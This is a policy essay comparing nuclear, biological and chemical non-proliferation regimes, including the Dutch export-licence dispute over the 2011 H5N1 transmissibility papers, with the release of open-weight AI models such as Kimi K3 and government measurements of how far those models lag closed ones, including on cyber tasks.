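The two results do not directly contradict each other, because a signed agreement may involve much less than a reactor, or something quite different. But Fuhrmann's result has a serious problem with cause and effect, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements, to learn and to have a cover story.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* challenges the wider belief, dating from at least an American report of 1946, that civil programmes lead to bombs. It accepts that civil programmes add to a country's technical ability, but argues that they also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. *Supply to Deny* adds that research on the dangers of assistance has drawn attention away from how supply supports non-proliferation. For instance, a country that can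 rely on imported fuel has less reason to build an enrichment plant.

On balance, the case against sensitive transfers is stronger than the case against civil ones. Kroenig's finding is based on few countries, but the route from an enrichment plant to a weapon is short, while the route from a power reactor is longer and gives inspectors and suppliers more chances to intervene.

### Tacit knowledge

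These studies record whether a country received help, but not how much of it the country could use. That depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down. For example, most cyclists could not write instructions that would let a stranger ride a bicycle on the first attempt.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. They argue that designers still relied on personal judgement, even though the laboratories' design software ran to as much as a million lines of code.

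The designers disagreed. In the version of the study printed in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they say a new designer with a suitable physics background needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Newcomers learn mainly by working with senior designers, much as apprentices do. One interviewee tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and found he could not. Estimates of the number of experienced designers in the whole country in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

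The history of the first bombs supports them. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. Within three years of its opening, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support to copy it and still took four years. MacKenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that this was slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

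Some of that time went on producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, so the delay does not measure tacit knowledge alone. The interviewees also had an interest in describing their own judgement as irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence strong but not conclusive. They concede that a newcomer benefits from knowing that others have succeeded, that civil nuclear work and conventional weapons work teach some of the skills, and that a crude bomb might need less expertise. (AI model weights may be a different case, since a recipient can run a model without knowing how its developer trained it.)

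Kroenig also thinks tacit knowledge matters, but he thinks a supplier can pass it on by sending people. France trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis watch its nuclear tests, neither of which a seller of blueprints and parts offers.

### When help slows a programme

Montgomery argues that help can slow a nuclear programme. In a 2013 chapter called "Stop Helping Me", he found that countries that built the bomb without assistance did so faster than those that had help. He suggested that help may keep a country's engineers from developing their own skills. A review of *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security*, the book that contains the chapter, reasonably objects that Montgomery counted the Soviet Union, Britain and France as unassisted, though all three had gained know-how from the wartime bomb project through espionage or by taking part.

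Selection bias is a problem here too, but in the opposite direction from Kroenig's study. Montgomery himself observes that the countries that seek help are often the least able to use it. They would probably have been slow without help, so their slowness does not prove that the help slowed them down.

Montgomery's account of the Khan network is more persuasive because he traces what happened inside each programme. His *Ringing In Proliferation* (2005) concluded that Iran, Libya and North Korea had not cut their development times significantly. In a later essay, he adds that the network exposed its customers, because they all used similar parts and intelligence agencies learned what to look for. Knowledge of Iran's machines later helped saboteurs damage them with the Stuxnet computer virus. North Korea's first test used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not speed it up.

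Montgomery goes too far in calling the overall result a success for non-proliferation. North Korea chose the better of Khan's designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery accepts that this has added to its stockpile. Iran based its enrichment plant at Natanz on what Khan had supplied, and has since enriched uranium to near weapons grade. The transfers may have slowed both countries for a decade and still left them with more capability than they would otherwise have had.

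### Libya and Pakistan

Libya received a more complete package from the Khan network than Pakistan had taken from Urenco, including a warhead design and finished components. Yet when Libya gave up its programme in 2003, the head of the IAEA said it was "in the very initial stages of development".

People and institutions explain much of the difference. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs for a bomb besides the material, including physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. Pakistan had some of these already and built up the rest. Along with the stolen designs, it got Khan, who had worked in the industry, and it later had Chinese technicians on site. Khan said that his Iranian and Libyan customers lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained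 manpower or technical know-how". He had a motive to play down the harm he had done, but the state of Libya's programme supports his claim.

Pakistan and Libya also differed in how much they wanted a bomb. Pakistan had fought several wars with India and had just seen it test a nuclear device. Libya faced no comparable threat, and may have wanted its programme partly as something to bargain away. A less committed government is less likely to spend years training engineers, so it is hard to tell how much of Libya's failure was due to lack of motive and how much to lack of skill.

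Libya also spent less time on its effort than Pakistan, which needed about fourteen years from the founding of Kahuta to its first weapon, even with China's help. Libya gave up about six years after it began buying from Khan, and might have got further with more time to learn. But it had not learned to make the parts itself, so it would have needed another supplier once governments had shut the network down.

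## Biological and chemical weapons, and the dispute over publishing bird flu research

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons forbid every member to make these weapons or pass them on. They deal less clearly with knowledge. In 2011 two laboratories wrote papers about bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals, and governments had to decide whether publishing them would give someone the means to make a biological weapon.

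### The two conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. It was negotiated by the same Geneva committee as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by then enlarged and renamed. Article I commits each party never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain germs or toxins as weapons, according to the text reproduced by NTI, an American security foundation. The ban covers types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine. Article III forbids parties to transfer what Article I bans, or to assist, encourage or induce others to make or acquire it, according to *Biological Weapons*, a summary from the UN disarmament centre UNRCPD.

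The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Article I, reproduced in full in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, bans both acquisition and transfer. No party may develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons, or transfer them "directly or indirectly" to anyone. Parties also may not use the weapons, prepare to use them, or assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the convention forbids. They must destroy any chemical weapons they have.

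Most of these verbs are also in the nuclear treaty, but it divides them between its two classes of members, while the two conventions apply all of them to every party. This removes the loophole that the United Arab Republic tried to close in 1967, because a party that helped an outsider make nerve gas would be in breach, whatever weapons either country had. Both conventions also require governments to enforce the bans against people and companies in their territory, which is close to the duty that Nigeria and the United Arab Republic wanted in the nuclear treaty.

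The biological convention forbids transfers to any recipient, but its clause on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. The equivalent clause in the chemical convention covers "anyone", which includes terrorist groups. Chemical terrorism was a practical concern by the time the convention came into force, since the Aum Shinrikyo sect had released sarin in the Tokyo underground in March 1995.

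India belongs to both conventions. It accepted the same duties as other members under the chemical convention, even though it had chemical weapons to declare and destroy. That supports Trivedi's claim that India objected to unequal treatment. But equal duties were easier for India to accept here than they would have been in the nuclear case. The great powers accepted them too, because they could do without these weapons. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969 partly because his advisers saw little military use for them, and few governments relied on germs or gas to deter an attack.

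### Why transfer needs its own ban

A ban on making weapons is not enough to prevent their transfer, partly because treaties bind only their members. NTI counts 193 states that have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, one that has signed without ratifying, and three that have done neither. If the convention banned only making weapons, a member could lawfully train chemists from one of those last four states and sell them a factory.

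Members may also be left with weapons they acquired before joining. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, 26 years after the convention came into force. Throughout that time it had weapons it could no longer lawfully make, and giving them to an ally would have been a quick way to dispose of them.

Some transfers also start from lawful stocks, so a ban on making weapons would not cover them. The chemical convention lets each party keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine and protection against attack. A party may send them only to another party, for the same purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country.

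Finally, governments cheat. The Soviet Union joined the biological convention in 1975 and ran a very large secret weapons programme for years afterwards. The convention had no inspectors, which made the programme hard to detect. When the Soviet state collapsed, Western governments worried that its unpaid scientists would sell their skills abroad. The ban on making the weapons had already failed by then, and the remaining task was to stop what the programme had produced from spreading.

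### Treaties that ban both acts, and controls on transfer alone

The table compares the two conventions with four other agreements. "Acquiring" includes making.

| Treaty or arrangement | Bans acquiring? | Bans or controls transferring? | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Bans it | All parties equally |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Bans it | All parties equally |
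| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Yes, for anti-personnel mines | Bans it, except for destroying mines or training people to clear them | All parties equally; the United States, Russia and China never joined |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Yes | Bans giving and receiving | All parties equally; no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | No | Bans some transfers and controls the rest | All parties equally; the United States and Russia are not parties |
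| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | No | Controls exports | 35 governments, by political promise only |

The 2017 nuclear ban treaty contains almost everything the critics of the 1960s asked for. Its parties may not make or transfer nuclear weapons, help anyone else get them, or let another country station them on their soil. It has not reduced any arsenal, because no country with nuclear weapons has joined. Equal duties also last only as long as members feel safe. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the Mine Ban Treaty.

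The rules in the last two rows do not restrict production. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a country may build or buy as many tanks and rifles as it likes. Before it exports them, it must assess whether the recipient might use them to commit serious violations of humanitarian law or human rights, and refuse if the risk is overriding. It may not authorise a transfer if it knows that the arms would be used for genocide or if a UN embargo forbids the transfer. The treaty does not apply when a state moves weapons abroad for its own forces and keeps ownership of them. NATO governments had relied on a similar distinction to defend stationing American nuclear bombs in Europe.

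The Missile Technology Control Regime fills a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers warheads but not the missiles that carry them. Seven Western governments created it in 1987 as a set of guidelines that each member applies through its own export licences. The strictest rules are for complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse by default to export these, and never to export the factories that make them. They decide case by case whether to export items on a longer list of parts and materials.

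Members can still make their own missiles, and some have very large arsenals. A country outside the regime, such as North Korea, also breaks no promise by developing its own. The regime therefore works best against countries that need imports, and it does nothing to stop those that can build missiles without them. It also treats members and outsiders unequally, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does. India was at a disadvantage as an outsider for decades before it joined in 2016.

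A similar group of exporters, the Australia Group, coordinates controls on chemicals, germs and related equipment. The European Union (EU) includes the group's lists in its binding regulation on dual-use exports. In 2011, few virologists had reason to know that the regulation covers certain strains of bird flu, and also "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop or produce a listed item.

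### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it have died. It had not spread easily between people, and scientists disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigated, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Both produced altered viruses that spread through the air between laboratory mammals. Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

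The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit details that would let others repeat the work. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called these recommendations non-binding and said the government was working on a way to give the full information to people with a legitimate need for it.

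The World Health Organization (WHO) brought flu experts together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They preferred full publication, after a public explanation of the research and a review of its safety and security, and saw no value in the censored versions. Six Dutch ministers and junior ministers reported this to parliament in a letter of 7 March, part of the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). The ministers pointed out that no specialist in security or non-proliferation had attended. They wanted the risk of proliferation to be weighed before the matter was settled on health grounds.

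The American board met again at the end of March and considered revised papers, unpublished data on the virus's spread and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought nobody could readily misuse the revised papers. They expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to withhold information about a disease that threatened them.

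The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could help someone do harm in the near term. They also doubted its benefits, because a virus in nature might evolve differently from one in a laboratory, and the surveillance systems of the time were too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The disagreement over benefits mattered as much as the one over danger. If health officials could not yet use the data, delaying publication would have done little harm, and publication could not be undone. But the dissenters had no workable alternative, because no secure system existed for sharing the details with selected people. The whole board agreed that the world needed one and that creating it raised difficult legal problems. Collins (2012) announced in April, in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, that the government accepted the majority's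 advice. He added that Fouchier's work was also subject to Dutch law and that the Dutch were conducting their own review.

### The Dutch demand for a licence

Dutch officials who wanted to stop or delay Fouchier's paper had very few powers to do so. An export licence seemed to be the only instrument available, according to a Dutch presentation to a 2015 meeting in Geneva, published by UNODA (2021). The government told Fouchier that he needed one to send his manuscript to *Science* in the United States. It had already issued a licence, with strict conditions, so that a small group of health experts could discuss the details at the WHO meeting.

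Fouchier at first intended to publish without a licence. *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that he described his study as basic research and as useful for developing vaccines and drugs. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

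Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible for exports, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that he was not banning publication. He was applying the rules, which required a licence to export a document about dual-use technology. On 23 April 2012 the government brought thirty specialists in health, science, security and non-proliferation to The Hague, including the two lead researchers and officials from Indonesia and Vietnam, where the virus was a present danger. According to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the meeting was meant only to inform the government's decision, not to reach conclusions.

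Fouchier applied for the licence the next day, under protest, and Bleker granted it three days later. Although the Dutch government had insisted on making its own judgement about proliferation, the only reason Bleker (2012) gave in his short letter announcing the decision, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, was that the American board had supported publication and the American government had agreed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper before *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both are free to read online.

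### Is publication an export?

The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to find out whether the government could demand such a licence again. Charatsis, a researcher on export controls who worked at the European Commission, gives the fullest English account of the legal arguments in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*.

In the simplest version of the government's case, the export was sending one manuscript from Rotterdam to an American journal, and Fouchier was the exporter because he could withdraw the paper at any time before publication. This version leaves out the harder question of publication itself, because the government was worried about what the readers of *Science* would do with the paper, not its editors.

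The EU regulation can also cover transfers to readers. For electronic transfers, the exporter is whoever decides to transmit controlled technology outside the EU or make it available there, and putting a paper on a public website makes it available outside the EU. But export licensing is designed for transfers to a particular recipient, whom officials can check. Anyone can read a published paper, and its author cannot exclude a particular country, let alone a particular person.

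Charatsis suggests that a journal sending a manuscript to reviewers in several countries outside the EU might need a licence for each, with either the author or the editor responsible. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist whom Arms Control Law interviewed, thought that, formally, a scientist could publish in a Dutch journal without a licence, even though the paper might spread worldwide within minutes. Conferences raise the same problem. Fouchier had described his first results in Malta, which is in the EU, but his audience could then take them to countries outside it.

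Two exemptions in the regulation might have made all this irrelevant. It does not control "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". It also does not control information in the public domain, meaning technology that "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

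The public-domain exemption is circular when applied to publication. An unpublished manuscript is not in the public domain, so a scientist needs a licence to send it abroad. Once a journal prints it, anyone can send it anywhere without one. The author therefore creates the exemption by publishing, which is the act the licence is supposed to control. The government can prosecute an author who publishes without permission, but the information is still in the public domain and no later reader needs a licence to send it abroad.

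The Dutch government applied the exemption only to what was already public at the moment of export, so a first publication always needed permission. This reading fits the words "has been made available". By contrast, the American rules that Charatsis describes exempt both research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share and technology that "has been or will be published". Under these rules, a scientist who intends to publish and has accepted no restriction on doing so is exempt even before publication.

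Both readings have drawbacks. The Dutch reading requires licences for a large amount of ordinary science. The European Society for Virology, which protested to the president of the European Commission, estimated that scientists in the Netherlands alone produce about a hundred papers a year on listed germs. The American reading avoids this, but it leaves the government without export powers over dangerous academic discoveries that nobody wants to keep secret, such as those in the two bird flu papers.

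Under the American approach, research also loses its exemption from control if the scientists agree to withhold results for commercial or security reasons. Charatsis finds this odd because a company may want to keep a harmless formula secret. The rule could also have interfered with the board's original plan. If Kawaoka had withheld the details and shared them only with selected health officials abroad, each transfer might have needed a licence, even though publishing them openly required none. Developers who publish their model weights can benefit from a similar exemption.

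### What the courts decided

At the first hearing, in the district court at Haarlem, both sides accepted that H5N1 and the technology for it were on the control list, but they disagreed about the exemptions. Fouchier said he had wanted to understand how flu viruses come to spread through the air, which was a question about fundamental principles. He also said his methods had been in the scientific literature for years, so the paper consisted of public knowledge applied systematically.

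The Foreign Ministry replied that the project might have a general aim, but the individual experiments had practical ones. It also denied that a study is public just because its methods are. It said the team had made new choices and got new results, and two leading journals would hardly have been interested otherwise. This last point is hard to answer, because a scientist who wants to publish in *Science* has to show that the work is new.

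In September 2013 the court ruled for the government on both exemptions. It held that exemptions should be read narrowly because the regulation's main purpose is to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and it cited Security Council resolution 1540. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports the court's view that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal". The judges accepted that licensing could delay research but gave security priority. Fouchier had also objected that no other EU country would have required a licence, so the rule would put Dutch scientists at a disadvantage. The court dismissed this as hypothetical.

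The ruling on public-domain information seems sound, since new results do not become public just because the methods used to get them already were. The ruling on basic research is weaker. Nearly every experiment has a practical goal in the sense that a researcher is trying to make something happen, so on this reading the exemption would protect very little laboratory work. Fouchier's position was also awkward. He defended publication by stressing how useful the work would be against a pandemic, but to avoid needing a licence he had to say that it had no specific practical aim. The exemption encourages scientists to play down the benefits of their work just when a government is weighing those benefits against the risks.

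The appeal court in Amsterdam then set the ruling aside, in a decision published on 15 July 2015, without deciding who was right. It held that the Haarlem court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had received his licence with no conditions attached and winning could not have improved his position. The appeal court would not rule on a question just because it might matter in future cases.

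So no Dutch judgment now in force settles whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper, or whether the bird flu studies were basic research. Neither court dealt with publication inside the EU. The Haarlem court's reasoning shows how its judges interpreted the exemptions, but it no longer has legal effect.

The government carried on as before. The health minister told parliament in October 2015 that the ruling left the export control system in place and that requiring a licence was not the same as banning a publication (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*). She was right that the appeal had not removed the requirement, although it had not upheld it either. In Van der Bruggen's view, a scientist who wants a ruling on the requirement must go to court after being refused a licence or before applying for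 one. Few would choose to do this, because they can publish much sooner by applying for the licence.

### Was it censorship?

Many scientists called the licence censorship. The research team had followed the safety rules of two countries, under a contract with an American government agency, and nobody had mentioned export law until the work was finished. Critics of the licence also argued on public health grounds that countries with outbreaks had supplied samples of the virus and had some claim to the results, and that other scientists need the full details to check a study and build on it.

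The government had a reasonable answer to the charge, since it let the paper appear uncut. Charatsis thinks officials really wanted to hold back the information worldwide until they had weighed the risks, and that the procedure gave them time. But a power to delay and possibly refuse publication is a power of censorship, even when used mildly. The better defence is that governments already exercise this power over nuclear research, as the health minister pointed out, and that a few biological results may be dangerous enough to deserve the same treatment.

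The danger of a paper depends partly on how much a reader can do with it. The Khan network's customers struggled despite getting far more complete help than a journal article offers, and even the Dutch minister thought a biological attack unlikely, partly because an effective weapon is so hard to make. However, a centrifuge plant needs thousands of precisely made parts and years of construction, whereas a group that overcame the difficulties of making a virus once would not need a large factory, because the virus copies itself. The nuclear experience is therefore only partly reassuring.

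The worst thing about the licence was its timing. By April 2012 the viruses existed, some reviewers and officials had read the manuscripts, and Fouchier had announced the main finding seven months before. Refusing the licence could have kept the details from most people, but it was already public that such viruses could be made.

The American board concluded that governments should identify such research early, not when a paper is ready to print. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences agreed. According to the Tweede Kamer, it advised scientists to assess the risks repeatedly during a project, considering the circumstances as well as lists of germs. It also proposed an independent committee to advise them. The government rejected the committee in October 2014, saying that its own export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer in September 2012,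 the Dutch ministries had admitted that they had no policy for handling dual-use research from application to publication.

### From publication to funding

American policy has since shifted from controlling the sharing of results to controlling the research that produces them. In October 2014 the government stopped funding some "gain-of-function" research, experiments that could make a germ more transmissible or more deadly. It later resumed funding under closer review, and in 2024 it combined its rules into a single policy for dual-use research and dangerous pathogens.

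President Trump ordered a stricter replacement in May 2025. The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States or abroad (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, 2026). It can apply to any biological agent if the work seeks certain outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing them, and the consequences for society could be serious. The previous policy depended mainly on a list of germs. Institutions must check all their life-science projects against the new criteria. Borderline projects can still get funding after an independent review of their risks and benefits. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

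The policy also forbids federally funded work that involves designated countries, institutions or people "of concern", and requires a risk assessment for other foreign projects that might threaten health or security. These rules affect who may take part in research, whereas the publication dispute was about where finished results could go.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who has long campaigned against such experiments, reads the policy as prohibiting work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If it had existed when they applied for their grants, their two laboratories would probably not have produced the disputed papers. A funding rule is easier to defend than a publication ban, because nobody has a right to a grant. It also stops the dangerous virus from being made, which an export licence cannot do.

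But the policy mainly binds institutions that seek US funding. Those that receive it must also monitor some research funded from other sources, while a foreign laboratory with its own funds is outside the policy. In the Netherlands, such a laboratory would still have to deal with export law. The EU replaced its dual-use regulation in 2021 but kept both exemptions, so a researcher in Fouchier's position could have the same dispute with the ministry.

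The American policy is more lenient toward purely computational research. According to Wain-Hobson, such research remains permitted unless it involves an entity of concern, and the ban applies once it leads to an actual germ that meets the definition. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor the use of AI in biology.

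## Open-weight releases and what they pass on

Readers of the two bird flu papers still needed a laboratory and skilled staff to make what the papers described, whereas a company that publishes an AI model's weights releases the finished product. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, has done this with several models. It opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In October it introduced an improved version, K3.1 Pro, and published its weights on 4 November.

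The first well-known open-weight release was accidental. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Within about a week someone had posted a file-sharing link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept spreading, and it could no longer choose who received the weights. By mid-March a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, and a team at Stanford University had trained it to follow instructions for less than $600, using answers from an OpenAI model. That July Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

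### What a recipient gets

Anyone may download K3, and the licence, reproduced in Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lets "any person" run, copy, alter, pass on or sell the model free of charge. Its main conditions are commercial. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use, so a ministry or a criminal gang that runs the model for itself only has to agree to obey the law.

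K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them, less than 4 per cent, for each fragment of text, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and K3 uses 16 of them for each fragment. The next fragment may need different experts, so the chips have to hold all the weights.

Moonshot released the weights at about 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes and need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each (1,400 divided by 80 is 17.5). The real file is a little larger because the format, MXFP4, adds an 8-bit scaling number for every 32 weights, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which needs 20 such chips. A working system needs somewhat more memory, because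 the chips must also store the text they are processing. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes and need 70 chips.

A medium-sized company can easily acquire twenty data-centre chips, and newer chips have more memory, so a single server with eight of them can hold K3. People who don't own the chips can rent them. Smaller models are also close behind. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

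Training K3 took far more computing than running it does. Training requires roughly six arithmetic operations for each active weight and each fragment of training text. K3's predecessor had 32 billion active weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion fragments, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), so its main training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If K3 was trained on the same amount of text, its run took about 10²⁵. An 80-gigabyte chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the twenty chips that can hold K3 would need almost forty years to train it. To finish in three months, Moonshot would have needed about 3,000 of these chips, not counting later training or failed experiments.

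A recipient skips all of that but does not receive the ability to repeat it. Moonshot described how it collected its training data but did not release the data, so outsiders cannot reproduce K3 from scratch, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out. They also don't get Moonshot's chips or engineers.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 passed on some know-how along with the weights. Moonshot published parts of its own software, including code that speeds up the model's calculations and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). It also published a 47-page technical report. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes one of the tools, which ran the 51 million isolated virtual computers in which K3 practised tasks during training. A competitor with thousands of chips could learn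 a good deal from this material, but a small group could do little with it except run the model.

A recipient can also keep training the model. Moonshot's next release, K3.1 Pro, shows how much this can add. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with a much larger amount of further training. Few recipients could afford to do the same, but all of them could start from K3's released weights.

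### Building on someone else's weights

Governments that want a national AI model have used this shortcut. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on weights from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one built on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. In Japan, the economy ministry subsidises computing for domestic AI developers, and one of them, ABEJA, used Qwen as the base for its Japanese-language models.

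Many private developers do the same. The ATOM project, which tracks the use of open models, found that 70 per cent of developers who built new models from existing ones between late 2023 and March 2026 used Qwen, according to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*. The share using Meta's Llama fell from about 40 per cent to about 10 per cent over the same period.

These national models are partly home-made and partly transferred, like India's 1974 device. Singapore's engineers chose the additional training text, ran the training, tested the result, and learned from doing it. But most of what the model can do came from Alibaba. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Singapore would keep the model it has but would need another supplier for the next one. This arrangement suits a government that mainly wants a model to handle Thai or Tamil well, but it does much less for one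 that wants to be able to build a frontier model on its own.

### How far behind the closed models

The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. The usual measure of the gap is how long ago a closed model first did as well, which depends heavily on the tests used.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese company, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, such that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It weighted cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek itself had reported,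 it performed about as well as models that were only two months old.

The eight-month gap reflected a large difference in ability. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, the best American model, scored 1260. That difference means GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task were more than ten times as high.

The disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI is probably part of a pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, and public questions can also end up in training data by accident. Private tests are the better guide to the risk of misuse, because attacking a real target involves problems that aren't on a published test.

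Later measurements mostly gave smaller gaps. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), similarly estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

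By December K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index to when the open model's weights were released. K3 was 95 days behind on its release and K3.1 Pro was 64. But the gap grows every day until the next open release, and by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

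| Source | Open model | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Combined index | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

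The size of the gap also depends on the test, which a single figure doesn't show. In the score table in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3.1 Pro is within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one test of command-line work, but on another programming test it scored 31.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 65.0. The gap may also widen again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented American chips and American companies are making distillation harder.

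### Help with cyberattacks

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published jointly by the British and American institutes four days before K3's weights came out, describes two exercises testing the model's hacking ability. One used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

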